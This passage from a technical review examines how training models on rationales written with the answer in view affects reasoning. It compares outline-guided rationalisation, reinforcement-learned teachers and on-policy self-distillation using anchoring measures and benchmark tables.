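| A solution the model had written with full help | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| A correct solution with all its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

When the model could see the whole solution, it wrote a seventh as much text and used a twentieth as many hedging words. Hedging words also became less frequent, falling from about 14 to 5 per 1,000 tokens. The model's average uncertainty about the next token, measured by entropy, fell from 0.385 to 0.218.

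The second row is the closest to ordinary rationalisation, where the hint is a final answer or a finished response and not someone else's full chain of thought. There the model wrote almost as much as it did unaided, and with almost as much doubt. A small hint may therefore leave the style of reasoning mostly intact. (It also left 22% of the answers wrong, although the prompt contained a correct write-up.)

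Kim and colleagues also showed the model the whole solution and told it to reason from scratch, skip nothing and include as much uncertainty as possible. Its solutions grew to 3,098 tokens with 31.4 hedging words, still far below the figures for solutions it wrote without that help. Wang and colleagues similarly asked for "Hmm" and "Wait" in their reverse-engineered plans. Such instructions seem to bring back some of the hedging words but little of the search that normally goes with them.

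### Three measures of dependence on the answer

Peng and colleagues studied the mismatch in their LMArena data, where the "answer" is a complete response. Sometimes a rationale's dependence on that response is obvious. In one plain rationale, about fans of women's football, the model wrote that its thinking "aligns perfectly with the structure and content of the assistant's provided response", which a student will not have. Most cases are less obvious, so the researchers defined three measures.

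The simplest is how much of the answer's wording appears in the rationale:

$$A_{\text{lex}} = \frac{\text{LCS}(r, y)}{|y|}$$

LCS is the length of the longest sequence of tokens that occurs in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed, and $|y|$ is the length of the answer. The final version of the paper also filters out overlap that comes from the question, since a rationale and an answer about the Moon will both contain the word "Moon". A model can lower this score by paraphrasing the answer while still depending on it just as much.

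The next measure, trajectory anchoring, is how much the visible answer reduces uncertainty about the rationale's next token:

$$A_{\text{traj}} = \frac{1}{|r|}\sum_t \Big[ H\big(p(\cdot \mid x, r_{<t})\big) - H\big(p(\cdot \mid x, y, r_{<t})\big) \Big]$$

Here $H$ is entropy. To save computation, the researchers calculated the difference at only five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through each rationale. In the pencil example, after "2 × 2 =", a model predicts 4 whether or not it has seen the answer, so the difference is close to zero. After "The boxes have pencils in them, which makes", a model without the answer must compute or guess the number, so the difference is larger. This is the most direct measure of the mismatch, because it compares predictions made with and without the answer at the same point in the same text.

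Probabilistic anchoring is how far the rationale makes the answer predictable. Let $\ell(y \mid c) = \frac{1}{|y|}\log_2 p(y \mid c)$ be the average log-probability per answer token in context $c$. Then

$$A_{\text{prob}} = \frac{\ell(y \mid x, r) - \ell(y \mid x)}{-\ell(y \mid x)}$$

with values below 0 or above 1 cut off at those limits. If each answer token costs 2 bits given the question alone and 1.9 bits given the rationale too, the score is 0.05.

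A good derivation ought to make its answer predictable, so a high score on this last measure isn't necessarily a flaw in a rationale. The expression "2 × 2" points to 4 at least as clearly as any sentence copied from an answer key. Peng and colleagues expect some predictability from valid reasoning, and take only a disproportionate amount to suggest that the rationale is a compressed copy of the answer. They add that the second and third measures can give different results, because a rationale may contain a lot of information about the answer even if the answer did little to steer its wording. They also had a judge check that rationales with low scores hadn't drifted off the subject, and about 99% still pointed to the right kind of response.

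The reply is reasonable for chatbot responses. Plain rationales removed 5.8% of the uncertainty about the reference response on average, compared with 0.26% for rationales written without that response. This comparison exaggerates the problem, because a request can have many good responses and an unaided rationale may lead to a different one. The measure would be of little use, however, on a mathematics problem with a single short answer, because any complete derivation would score close to 1, whoever wrote it.

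### Telling the model not to reveal the answer

The intuitive remedy is to tell the model to keep the answer out of its reasoning. Peng and colleagues tell it three times in the prompt not to state or hint at anything from the solution. A harsher version of the prompt adds that a model that leaks the solution will be "severely punished by the Almighty Ruler".

The table shows results for 1,000 rationales per method, scored with Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model. Lower scores are better. All scores are on a common scale, where rationales written without the answer set the low end and the median of the researchers' four main methods is about 50. The scores aren't percentages. The last row is for the outline method described below.

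| Instruction to the writer | Overlap with the answer's wording | Answer's effect on the next token | Predictability of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the answer | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Explain it without revealing it | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Write an outline first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

The instruction slightly reduced overlap and predictability, while the answer's effect on the next token grew. The harsher prompt did no better than the milder one on the next-token measure.

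In their February 2026 preprint, Peng and colleagues made a stronger claim that hiding the answer makes matters worse, reporting increases on both of the deeper measures. At that stage the middle measure, entropic anchoring, was based on how much uncertainty varied over a rationale and how abruptly it jumped between steps. When they repeated the analysis against rationales written without the answer, the difference in entropic anchoring nearly vanished (10.88 for plain rationales and 10.65 for those written under instructions to hide the answer), and the increase in predictability disappeared too. The old anchoring measure also tended to rise with a rationale's length. They replaced it with the next-token measure and wrote in the appendix that the earlier claim was no longer robust. In the abstract on the conference website, they still report increases on both of the deeper measures.

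That leaves one measure on which the instruction increases the answer's influence. With Qwen3-8B as the scoring model, that measure rises only from 49.6 to 50.8. The overlap scores in that check are identical to the first set, so it is probably a rescoring of the same rationales, not an independent replication. There is good evidence that forbidding the answer doesn't remove its influence, but only weak evidence that doing so increases it.

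Peng and colleagues explain the increase by analogy with a finding in psychology. People told not to think of a white bear tend to think of it more, and the psychologist Daniel Wegner proposed that this happens because avoiding a thought requires monitoring for it. A model told not to reveal an answer might likewise have to keep checking its text against that answer. The researchers call this a hypothesis and list predictions they haven't tested. For example, a model under such an instruction should attend more to the answer while it writes, and altering its internal representation of the answer should change the rationale more.

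Research on other tasks partly supports the idea. In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and Tandon (2025) told models not to mention a concept and found that it became more accessible immediately afterwards, especially when a long or related passage followed the instruction. They traced part of this effect to a few attention heads in the models' middle layers that amplified the forbidden word, while earlier layers suppressed it. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) found that a forbidden concept was much easier to recover from a model's internal states than an absent one, but harder than one that the prompt simply mentioned. The strong form of the hypothesis requires a forbidden concept to be easier to recover than a mentioned one.

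The next-token result could also have a more mundane explanation. If a rationale alludes to a conclusion without naming it, a reader who hasn't seen the conclusion will be unsure what comes next, while one who has will hardly be affected. That would widen the gap even without any monitoring.

### Writing an outline first

The method that Peng and colleagues propose instead, structural skeleton-guided reasoning, has the model write an outline before the rationale. Each line has one of eight tags (plan, retrieve, infer, evaluate, summarise, backtrack, reflect or branch) and a short description of what the step does, but not its result. "Calculate the ratio" is allowed, and "calculate 0.5" isn't. The model then writes the full rationale with the question, the answer and the outline all in view:

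$$s \sim p(s \mid x, y), \qquad r \sim p(r \mid x, y, s)$$

The outline is meant to give the model something to follow other than the answer. It can also carry only limited information about the answer. Each tag is one of eight, so it carries at most three bits, and the tags of a ten-step outline carry at most 30 bits about the answer, plus whatever the descriptions reveal. The researchers prove a bound of this form, but it covers only the outline. The answer is still in the prompt when the model writes the rationale, and the theory does not rule out the model using it.

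The descriptions can also give away a good deal. *SSR-RCoT-16K*, the page for a dataset released with the paper, illustrates the method with the question of why the Moon looks larger near the horizon, which is an illusion. One step in the outline is to separate physical size from "perceptual interpretation", and the next is to check the explanation against the "known visual-illusion framing". The outline therefore assumes the idea of an illusion, which a student would have to think of unaided.

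Across the whole collection, the outlines shared less wording with the answers than the rationales did (4.7% versus 11.4%). In another test, the researchers kept the question, swapped in a different answer and had the model rewrite the rationale. On a scale of how much the text changed, plain rationales scored 0.81 and outlined ones 0.80, so the outlined rationales still depended heavily on the answer they were given. The method nonetheless improved all three anchoring scores, and differences in length were too small to explain the improvement.

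The researchers also tried tying the rationale more closely to the outline, with one paragraph developing each line. The answer's effect on the next token fell further, from 33.3 to 27.8, but the answer's predictability rose from 40.8 to 44.1. Forcing each step into a fixed set of fields made the text formulaic, and more than half of the paragraphs were one sentence long.

Models often follow the outline format badly, by omitting tags or putting results in the descriptions, so Peng and colleagues also trained a writer for it:

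1. Qwen3-Max, the strongest model in the pipeline, writes rationales for a set of questions and answers.
2. Qwen3-235B-Instruct divides each rationale into steps and turns the steps into an outline.
3. The researchers fine-tune Qwen3-235B-Instruct to produce the outline $s$ from the question and answer, and then the rationale $r$ from all three. The loss is $-\log p(s \mid x, y) - \log p(r \mid x, y, s)$.
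4. The fine-tuned model writes outlined rationales for 100,000 other questions, and the students train on those.

The table shows the students' ArenaHard scores after training on 100,000 examples of each kind.

| Student | Plain rationales | Told to hide the answer | Outlined | Outlined, from the trained writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50.8 | 51.5 | 56.3 | 59.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.2 | 68.8 | 70.1 | 72.0 |
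| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 41.7 | 42.3 | 46.1 | 50.8 |
| NBG4-3B-Base | 32.4 | 32.9 | 34.6 | 37.2 |

Outlines helped every student. The instruction to hide the answer helped a little here but lowered scores on MultiChallenge, a test of long conversations. Qwen3-8B scored 38.2 on that test with plain rationales, 35.5 with the instruction and 33.0 with the harsher version of it.

Writing the whole outline first seems to matter most. When the model mixed outline lines into the rationale as it went, Qwen3-8B's ArenaHard score fell from 59.5 to 52.2, close to the score for plain rationales. Leaving out the descriptions gave a score of 53.4, and leaving out the tags gave 55.8.

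The extra gain from the trained writer is harder to interpret because part of it may be ordinary distillation from a stronger model. That writer was trained on Qwen3-Max's rationales, while the results in the other columns came from Qwen3-235B-Instruct without this training. A useful control would be a writer fine-tuned on the same rationales with the outlines left out.

### The fall on competition mathematics

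In the paper, training Qwen3-8B on plain rationales lowered its score on the AIME 2025 mathematics exam from 70.0% to 33.3%, equivalent to solving 10 of the 30 problems instead of 21.

| Training rationales | Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | Qwen3-32B, AIME 2025 | Qwen3-8B, GPQA | Qwen3-32B, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 70.0 | 73.3 | 58.1 | 64.1 |
| Plain | 33.3 | 56.7 | 49.5 | 60.6 |
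| Told to hide the answer | 35.0 | 52.5 | 51.0 | 60.1 |
| Outlined | 40.0 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 62.7 |
| Outlined, from the trained writer | 44.2 | 59.2 | 56.6 | 65.2 |

Peng and colleagues attribute the collapse to the training data, which consisted of chatbot requests with little competition mathematics. The rationales were probably also far too short for such problems. Those in the measurement experiments averaged roughly 350 tokens, whereas reasoning models often write more than 10,000 on a hard problem. Training on such short rationales might have stopped a student from reasoning at length even if they had been written without the answer in view.

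To separate these causes, someone would have to train the same student on unaided rationales for the same requests and test it on AIME. The paper and its appendices don't include that control. The researchers did train Qwen3-8B on unaided responses in a smaller experiment, but they reported only its ArenaHard score.

The rows of the table can still be compared because all the trained students saw the same requests. Changing only how the writer produced the rationales recovered 10.9 of the 36.7 points that Qwen3-8B had lost, or about 30%. For Qwen3-32B, it recovered 2.5 of 16.6 points, and outlines without the trained writer recovered nothing. The way the rationales were written therefore explains some of the loss, but it is unknown how much of the rest comes from the visible answer.

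Kim and colleagues ran the missing kind of control on a different model, using mathematics problems for training. They had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B write 800 correct solutions unaided and 800 with a full worked solution in the prompt, then fine-tuned a copy of the model on each set.

| Training data | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 54.8 | 37.9 | 89.1 | 92.2 |
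| Unaided solutions | 51.0 | 40.0 | 87.7 | 90.9 |
| Solutions written with a worked solution in view | 20.2 | 12.7 | 57.0 | 65.5 |

The model performed roughly the same after training on its own unaided solutions, but training on the guided ones cut its AIME 2025 score by two thirds, even though every solution ended in the right answer and the subject matched the tests. This is the best evidence that training on text written with help can seriously harm a model that must work without that help. It also shows that the harm can occur without off-topic data.

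It doesn't settle the cause of Qwen3-8B's fall, because the model had much more help than in most rationalisation. The prompt contained a complete chain of thought, which the model could compress from about 12,000 tokens to 2,000. Giving the model only a final write-up barely changed its style, and Kim and colleagues did not fine-tune on solutions written with that smaller amount of help. Fine-tuning on them would show whether a modest hint is harmless or does damage that can't be seen in the solutions' length and hedging words.

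To test whether the missing doubt itself matters, they penalised the ten hedging words during reinforcement learning with GRPO, even in correct solutions. The model's accuracy fell, so words like "wait" appear to help it reason. But the solutions also got shorter, so the test can't fully separate the effect of expressing less doubt from that of having less room to act on it.

### Outlined rationales against unaided attempts

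Peng and colleagues included the trained writer in their comparison with best-of-three selection, which used 16,000 requests and Qwen3-8B as the student. The table lists the trained writer's score alongside the scores given earlier, with the model that wrote each set of training data.

| Training data | Writer | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|
| Single unaided attempt | Qwen3-Max-Preview | 45.2 |
| Best of three unaided attempts | Qwen3-Max-Preview | 46.7 |
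| Plain rationalisation | Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 44.0 |
| Outlined rationalisation | Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 48.2 |
| Outlined rationalisation, trained writer | Fine-tuned Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 55.1 |

The untrained student scored 25.8, so every kind of data helped a lot. The page for *SSR-RCoT-16K* gives uncertainties of about 1.5 points either way for most of these scores, and lists the single unaided attempt at 43.8 instead of 45.2. On these figures, only the trained writer is clearly ahead. Plain rationalisation is level with a single attempt, and the 1.5-point lead of outlined rationalisation over best-of-three could be chance.

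The examples being compared also differ in more than the method that produced them. The unaided attempts came from a stronger model, which favours them. But the rationalised examples ended in responses that Qwen3-Max had improved over several rounds by writing many candidates, scoring them and merging the best parts, while the unaided examples ended in the model's single attempt or the best of three. Since ArenaHard's judge marks the final response, a student that learned from the polished responses could score higher even if the rationales contributed nothing.

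Plain rationalisation used the same polished responses but did no better than a single raw attempt, which suggests that its rationales, or the weaker model that wrote them, hurt the student's performance. A fairer baseline for the 55.1 result than best-of-three would be unaided sampling with as many attempts as the polishing used and the same judge choosing among them.

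## Teachers that see the answer and students that do not

An outline changes how a hinted rationale reads, but the student still trains on text from a model that had the answer. Two newer designs use known answers differently. In one, developers train the model that writes the rationales and reward it for those a student could have followed without the answer. In the other, the student writes an attempt from the question alone, and a copy of the model that has the answer scores each token of that attempt.

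### A reward for rationales that a student can follow

Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, trained a 7-billion-parameter teacher to explain solutions instead of finding them. Given a question $x$ and a worked solution $y$, the teacher writes a rationale $r$ that connects them. Software then puts the text in the order a student needs: question, rationale, solution. Another 7-billion-parameter model stands in for the student, and the teacher's reward depends on the probabilities $p_S$ this model assigns to the text.

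The first part of the reward measures how well the rationale prepares the student for the solution:

$$R_{\text{sol}} = \operatorname{avg}_t \log p_S(y_t \mid x, r, y_{<t}) + \alpha \min_t \log p_S(y_t \mid x, r, y_{<t})$$

The minimum stops one very surprising token from disappearing in the average. On its own, this part would favour a rationale that simply repeats the solution. Wang and colleagues had the same problem when they searched for plans with low perplexity, and told the model not to copy. Cetin and colleagues subtract a penalty instead. At each token of the rationale, they compare the teacher's prediction, made with the solution in view, with the student's prediction from the question alone:

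$$D_t = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_T(\cdot \mid x, y, r_{<t}) \,\|\, p_S(\cdot \mid x, r_{<t})\big)$$

$$R_{\text{gap}} = \operatorname{avg}_t D_t + \alpha \max_t D_t$$

The full reward is $R_{\text{sol}} - \lambda R_{\text{gap}}$, with $\lambda = 3$ and $\alpha = 0.01$. A rationale that is badly formatted or too long gets an extra penalty of 1.

In the earlier problem of two whole numbers with a sum of 17 and a product of 60, a teacher that sees the answer might give "5" a probability of 0.9 after the word "Try", and a student that doesn't might give it 0.1. If we treat all other tokens as a single alternative, $D_t$ at that point is about 1.76. In a 20-token rationale with no other gaps, the penalty is $3 \times (1.76/20 + 0.01 \times 1.76) \approx 0.32$. A rationale that works through the possible pairs in order has no such gap, so its penalty is close to zero. If the teacher padded the first rationale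 to 200 tokens, the averaged part of the penalty would fall from 0.26 to 0.03, but the part from the maximum would stay at 0.05 regardless of length.

This reward is closely related to rejection sampling. If it used sums over tokens instead of averages, with $\lambda = 1$ and $\alpha = 0$, its expected value would be

$$\log p_S(y \mid x) - \mathrm{KL}\big(p_T(r \mid x, y) \,\|\, p_S(r \mid x, y)\big)$$

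The best possible teacher would then sample rationales from $p_S(r \mid x, y)$, the posterior from which rejection sampling draws. With the actual settings the match is only approximate, but the reward pushes hinted rationales toward this posterior without requiring a correct unhinted sample. The reward also ranks rationales for problems that neither model can solve, where a right-or-wrong reward would be the same for every attempt.

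### Results against larger teachers

Cetin and colleagues trained the teacher with GRPO for 125 steps on fewer than 17,000 mathematics and coding problems. They then had it write rationales for the same problems and fine-tuned students on the unedited text. The table compares these students with others trained on rationales that DeepSeek-R1 wrote for the same problems and another model cleaned up. Scores are percentages averaged over AIME 2024, MATH-500 and GPQA.

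| Student | Writer of the rationales | 1,000 examples | 17,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (39.2 untrained) | DeepSeek-R1 | 42.4 | 46.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7B teacher | 47.4 | 49.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (53.2 untrained) | DeepSeek-R1 | 65.6 | 71.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 7B teacher | 71.4 | 73.2 |

Students trained on the 7B teacher's text did better in all four comparisons, even when the student was more than four times the teacher's size. But with the full 17,000 examples, the margins were small. Each student made one attempt per question, and the lead on AIME was one problem out of 30 at both student sizes. On the coding test LiveCodeBench, the 7B student did slightly worse with the 7B teacher's rationales (34.6%) than with DeepSeek-R1's (36.1%).

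The small teacher also depended on DeepSeek-R1. Before reinforcement learning, Cetin and colleagues briefly fine-tuned it on DeepSeek-R1's rationales, and the model that stood in for the student had trained on them too. The experiment therefore shows that a small model can improve on a large one's explanations after learning from them, but not that the large one was unnecessary.

A test the researchers ran before the reinforcement learning gives better evidence for the reward. The teacher wrote 16 rationales for every problem, and the researchers ranked them by reward. They then built 16 datasets, one from all the top-ranked rationales, one from all the second-ranked, and so on, and trained a 7B student on each. Dataset rank and student score had a correlation above 0.89. The questions, solutions and teacher were the same throughout, so the difference in scores must come from the rationales.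 Training on the top-ranked set alone gave 90% of the gain from training on DeepSeek-R1's text. Ordinary hinted rationales can evidently be good training data if developers have a way to pick the right ones.

Cetin and colleagues also compared solutions written with and without the hint by models of the same size. They trained a 7B model with ordinary reinforcement learning, had it solve problems unaided, and used its solutions to prepare a fresh copy for another round. This copy averaged 38.6%, or 43.9% if GPT-4.1-mini rewrote the solutions first. A copy prepared with the explaining teacher's rationales reached 50.5% after the same final training. But the unaided model, unlike the explaining teacher, apparently had no early training on DeepSeek-R1's text, so the gap isn't due to the hint alone.

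### Scoring the student's own attempt

On-policy self-distillation adds no hinted text to the training set. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, use one model in two roles:

1. The student reads only the question and writes an attempt of up to 1,024 tokens.
2. The teacher, a frozen copy of the starting model, reads the question, a reference solution, and an instruction to solve the problem in its own way. It writes nothing. It goes through the student's attempt and computes, at every position, how probable each possible next token would be.
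3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

If $\hat r$ is the student's attempt, $c$ the reference solution and $\theta_0$ the frozen weights, the loss for one question is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat r \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{1}{|\hat r|}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x, c, \hat r_{<t}) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, \hat r_{<t})\big)\right]$$

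*One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a critical review of the method, shows from its gradient that, at each position, training pushes a token's raw score in proportion to the teacher's probability minus the student's. If the student gives "5" a probability of 0.1 and the teacher gives it 0.9, training strongly raises the score for "5". GRPO, by contrast, applies the same weight to every token in an attempt. With the reviewed method, a wrong attempt also produces as much feedback as a right one, so a problem that the student never solves still contributes to training.

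Zhao and colleagues tested the method on three sizes of Qwen3. The figures are average percentages over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, another mathematics competition.

| Model | Untrained | Fine-tuned on reference solutions | GRPO, best | Self-distillation, best | Self-distillation, after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.1 | 35.8 | 37.7 | 43.4 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.2 | 58.6 | 62.7 | 63.6 | 61.4 |
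| Qwen3-8B | 61.8 | 59.8 | 64.0 | 64.8 | 63.4 |

Fine-tuning on the reference solutions made every model worse, but showing the same solutions to a teacher helped. The "best" columns use each model's highest-scoring saved version on the tests, which inflates both methods' scores. At the fixed end point, the 4B model had gained only 0.2 points, and the advantage over GRPO is clear only for the smallest model.

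Self-distillation used one short attempt per problem, while GRPO used eight attempts of up to 16,000 tokens. Self-distillation therefore generates much less text, but it saves less computation than that difference suggests, and the saving comes from needing fewer steps. Robert and Qader cite measurements on Qwen3-8B in which one step of self-distillation took 20.6 seconds and one step of GRPO took 11.2 seconds at an equal budget.

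### The part of the mismatch that remains

Self-distillation teaches the student what to do after a bad guess, because the student trains on its own text, including its mistakes. If it tries 6 and 11 for the problem above and gets 66, the loss includes a target for the next word. During training, each token therefore follows the kind of text the student will produce when it works alone.

The target still depends on the answer. On a training problem, the student can memorise the "5" that the teacher favours after "Try". On a new problem, it can at most have learned a kind of average of the teacher's predictions over the answers that seem possible to it. A student that has learned this average names a pair immediately, as the teacher does, but lacks the teacher's information about which pair to name.

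Robert and Qader point out that robotics researchers faced this problem earlier. In one project, a driving program with an exact map of the scene taught another that had only a camera, which worked because the camera image contained most of what was on the map. Imitation fails when the teacher acts on information that the student can't recover from its input. The answer to a mathematics problem is an awkward case because the student can recover it from the question, but only by solving the problem.

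According to the studies they review, a teacher that has the solution raises the probability of words the solution already implies and lowers the probability of words like "wait" and "maybe". Kim and colleagues saw the same pattern in text that a model wrote with the full solution available. Here, the teacher passes the pattern to the student through its scores rather than through text it writes.

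### How much the reference solution adds

Qwen3 models can answer directly or think at length first, depending on a setting. Zhao and colleagues had the student write with thinking off, had the teacher score with thinking on, and tested the trained student with thinking on. The teacher's predictions would therefore have differed from the student's even if the teacher had not seen a reference solution, and the student might have improved because of that difference alone.

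In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) tested this by removing the reference. They built AMPLE-MATH, a set of 5,319 problems, each with six references that share the same answer but contain different amounts of reasoning. The table shows some of the results for Qwen3-1.7B as gains in percentage points over the untrained model. The "similar problems" are a test set from the same source, and the untrained model solved them about 80% of the time. The competitions are the three that Zhao and colleagues used.

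| What the teacher had besides the question | Average length in tokens | Similar problems, step 100 | Competitions, step 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1.8 | 4.1 |
| The answer to another problem | 13 | 1.7 | 4.1 |
| The correct answer | 13 | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| A clean solution | 526 | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| A full reasoning trace | 4,916 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

Much of the gain appeared without any reference, and another problem's answer did just as well. With a clean solution, the gain was 1.30 points larger than without a reference (95% interval 0.20 to 2.41). However, Zhang and colleagues made six such comparisons, which raises the chance of a false positive, and this result is not statistically significant after correcting for that.

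The gains were largest on problems that the untrained model never solved in four direct attempts but solved 62% of the time with thinking on. Zhang and colleagues suggest that, because the two modes share weights, learning from a thinking teacher while answering directly makes an existing ability easier to use.

The reference does matter, however. Replacing the clean solution with one of similar length from another problem lowered accuracy by 1.95 points, and the same swap for a list of key steps lowered it by 2.15 points. Each figure comes from a single training run. In SmolLM3-3B, a model from a different family, a full trace added 2.0 points at step 50. By step 100 that model's accuracy had fallen below its starting point with or without a reference, though by less with the full trace.

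Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* by examining the teacher's scores. On a sample attempt by Qwen3-8B, the teacher assigned very similar probabilities with and without the reference solution. In their experiments, switching the thinking mode had a much larger effect than the reference.

The amount of detail in the reference also seems to matter little. In *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave teachers either the full solution, which averaged 657 tokens, or one of several shorter texts, including one of about 18 tokens that named only the problem's category. The figures are average percentages over the same three competitions, using the best saved version of the model for each.

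| Student | Untrained | Full solution | Category only | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.9 | 43.9 | 43.6 | 42.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 60.3 | 63.4 | 64.6 | 63.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.1 | 66.7 | 67.2 | 66.8 |

Showing the teacher a problem's category worked about as well as showing it a complete solution, even though the category gives almost no information about how to solve the problem. The answer alone came within 0.2 points of the full solution for the two larger models. Robert and Qader had ranked the bare answer as the riskiest thing to show a teacher, though they warned that their evidence was incomplete. These results give little support for ranking the bare answer as the riskiest.

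### Losses on long reasoning

In all of these experiments the student wrote short, direct attempts during training. Zhang and colleagues also trained students that thought at length, and these got worse instead of better. At step 50, Qwen3-1.7B did worse than before training with each of the three references they tried, as did SmolLM3-3B with the one they tried. Several things changed at once, since the attempts were longer as well as in a different mode, and the training loss covered only their first 1,024 tokens.

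One possible cause of the harm is the pressure against words like "wait". But Zhang and colleagues found the same pressure on short attempts, where training helped, as on long ones, where it hurt. When they dropped or reduced the loss at such words, the student used them about as often as before and was no more accurate. They ran that test only on short attempts, so the pressure could still cause the harm on long ones.

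He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge*, argue that the effect on thinking explains nearly everything. They turned thinking off for both teacher and student, which rules out transfer between modes, and trained the student to match a teacher that had the full solution. Qwen3-1.7B's responses shrank from about 3,900 tokens to 2,500, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 14.8% to about 9.4%. The 4B and 8B models also wrote less and did worse.

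They then trained students to move away from the teacher. If $p$ is the student's distribution over the next token and $q$ the teacher's, the new target for each token $v$ is

$$p^*(v) \propto p(v)\left(\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}\right)^n$$

With $n = 1$, if the student gives "wait" a probability of 0.20 and the teacher gives it 0.16, the target is about 0.25. Students trained this way wrote far longer responses and scored much higher. On AIME 2024, the best versions of the 1.7B, 4B and 8B models reached 41.0%, 67.1% and 73.8%, up from 14–27% before training. Reference solutions taken from unrelated problems worked nearly as well (40.0%, 60.4% and 71.5%). With $n = 1$, however, responses kept growing until they hit the limit of 32,000 tokens, and by step 60 no model finished any answer.

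### How far the "thinking switch" result goes

The training curves come from 30 problems and one random seed. Robert and Qader note that a single problem moves an AIME score by more than three points, and that changing the sampling seed can move it by up to fifteen. Direct imitation lowered the smallest model's score by only about five points, so the main evidence that it does harm is that all three models declined. The gains from moving away are too large to be due to chance. He et al. tested the selected models on seven benchmarks, including science and logic, and the average rose by 18 points for the smallest model and 27 for the other two.

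Much of this gain may come from an ability the models already had. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, the Qwen3 models without further training scored 51.5%, 74.9% and 75.8% on AIME 2024 with thinking turned on. The sampling settings differ slightly, but none of the reversed students beat its own starting model in that mode. This fits the idea of a thinking switch, and it means the method has not been shown to improve a model that already thinks at length.

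He and colleagues also claim that standard self-distillation works only because it secretly moves the student away from the teacher. This depends on clipping, a cap on how much any one token in the vocabulary can add to the loss. Zhao and colleagues introduced it because words of style differed far more between teacher and student than mathematical ones. Suppose that the next word can only be "wait" or "so", and that the student gives them probabilities of 0.20 and 0.80 while the teacher gives them 0.16 and 0.84. The contributions to the loss are

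$$0.84 \ln\frac{0.84}{0.80} \approx 0.041 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.16 \ln\frac{0.16}{0.20} \approx -0.036$$

He and colleagues cap each contribution at $10^{-7}$. The contribution for "so" is above the cap, so raising the probability of "so" no longer reduces the loss. The contribution for "wait" still falls as the student's probability for "wait" rises. By their derivation, training then moves that probability towards 0.33, although the teacher's is 0.16.

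Tan and Hong (2026), in *Self-Supervised On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, and Zhang and colleagues both use a cap of 0.05, which they describe as following Zhao's method. In this example, neither contribution reaches that cap, so the student moves towards the teacher as intended. A reversal could still happen where the student and teacher disagree strongly, but the experiments with a cap of $10^{-7}$ don't show how often it happens at 0.05.

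Another of their experiments avoids the clipping question. A stronger model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, taught Qwen3-1.7B by scoring its attempts, once with the reference solution in the teacher's prompt and once without. The student averaged 53.6% over the seven benchmarks when the teacher didn't have the solution, slightly better than the 51.2% it averaged when the teacher did.

### References that are wrong or home-made

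If the reference matters so little, it may not need to be correct. Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information*, using solutions from a larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They chose problems that the larger model had solved correctly in one attempt and incorrectly in another, and trained 4-billion-parameter students with one solution or the other. The figures are changes in percentage points.

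| Training method | Solution | Text problems | Problems with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-distillation | Correct | +1.95 | +3.69 |
| Self-distillation | Incorrect | +1.95 | +2.98 |
| Fine-tuning on the solution | Correct | −5.65 | +2.06 |
| Fine-tuning on the solution | Incorrect | +0.56 | +0.93 |

To find out why, they compared the directions in which different references pushed the student's predictions, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. For problems with images, two different correct solutions scored 0.77, a correct and an incorrect solution scored 0.72, and solutions to two different problems scored only 0.34. Replacing only the final answer in a correct solution barely changed the push. An incorrect solution from a strong model usually contains plenty of sound reasoning, which seems to affect the teacher's scores more than the final answer does.

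The answer had little chance to matter, though, because 69% of the students' attempts reached the 1,024-token limit before stating an answer. Radevski and colleagues also used only problems that the larger model could sometimes solve, so the incorrect solutions were probably close to correct.

The results on images are the best evidence that a student can learn something from a reference. The student was Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, which has no thinking mode. It gained 3.69 points from the larger model's correct solutions but only 1.02 from its own, and most of the improvement came on problems that the larger model could solve and the student couldn't. A reference may therefore add little when it explains what the student can already work out, and more when it comes from a better reasoner.

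Tan and Hong get the reference solution from rejection sampling. Their method samples a group of attempts, shows the teacher the shortest correct one, and has it score the opening of the longest wrong one. They add the resulting loss to ordinary GRPO and weight it by $4p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of correct attempts, so the loss counts most when half the attempts succeed. Qwen3-8B averaged 65.6% on the three competitions, 1.6 points more than with GRPO alone and 0.8 more than with standard self-distillation. Smaller models did better overall with outside solutions. The method doesn't help on problems where every attempt fails, because there is no correct solution to show the teacher.

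### Performance on new problems

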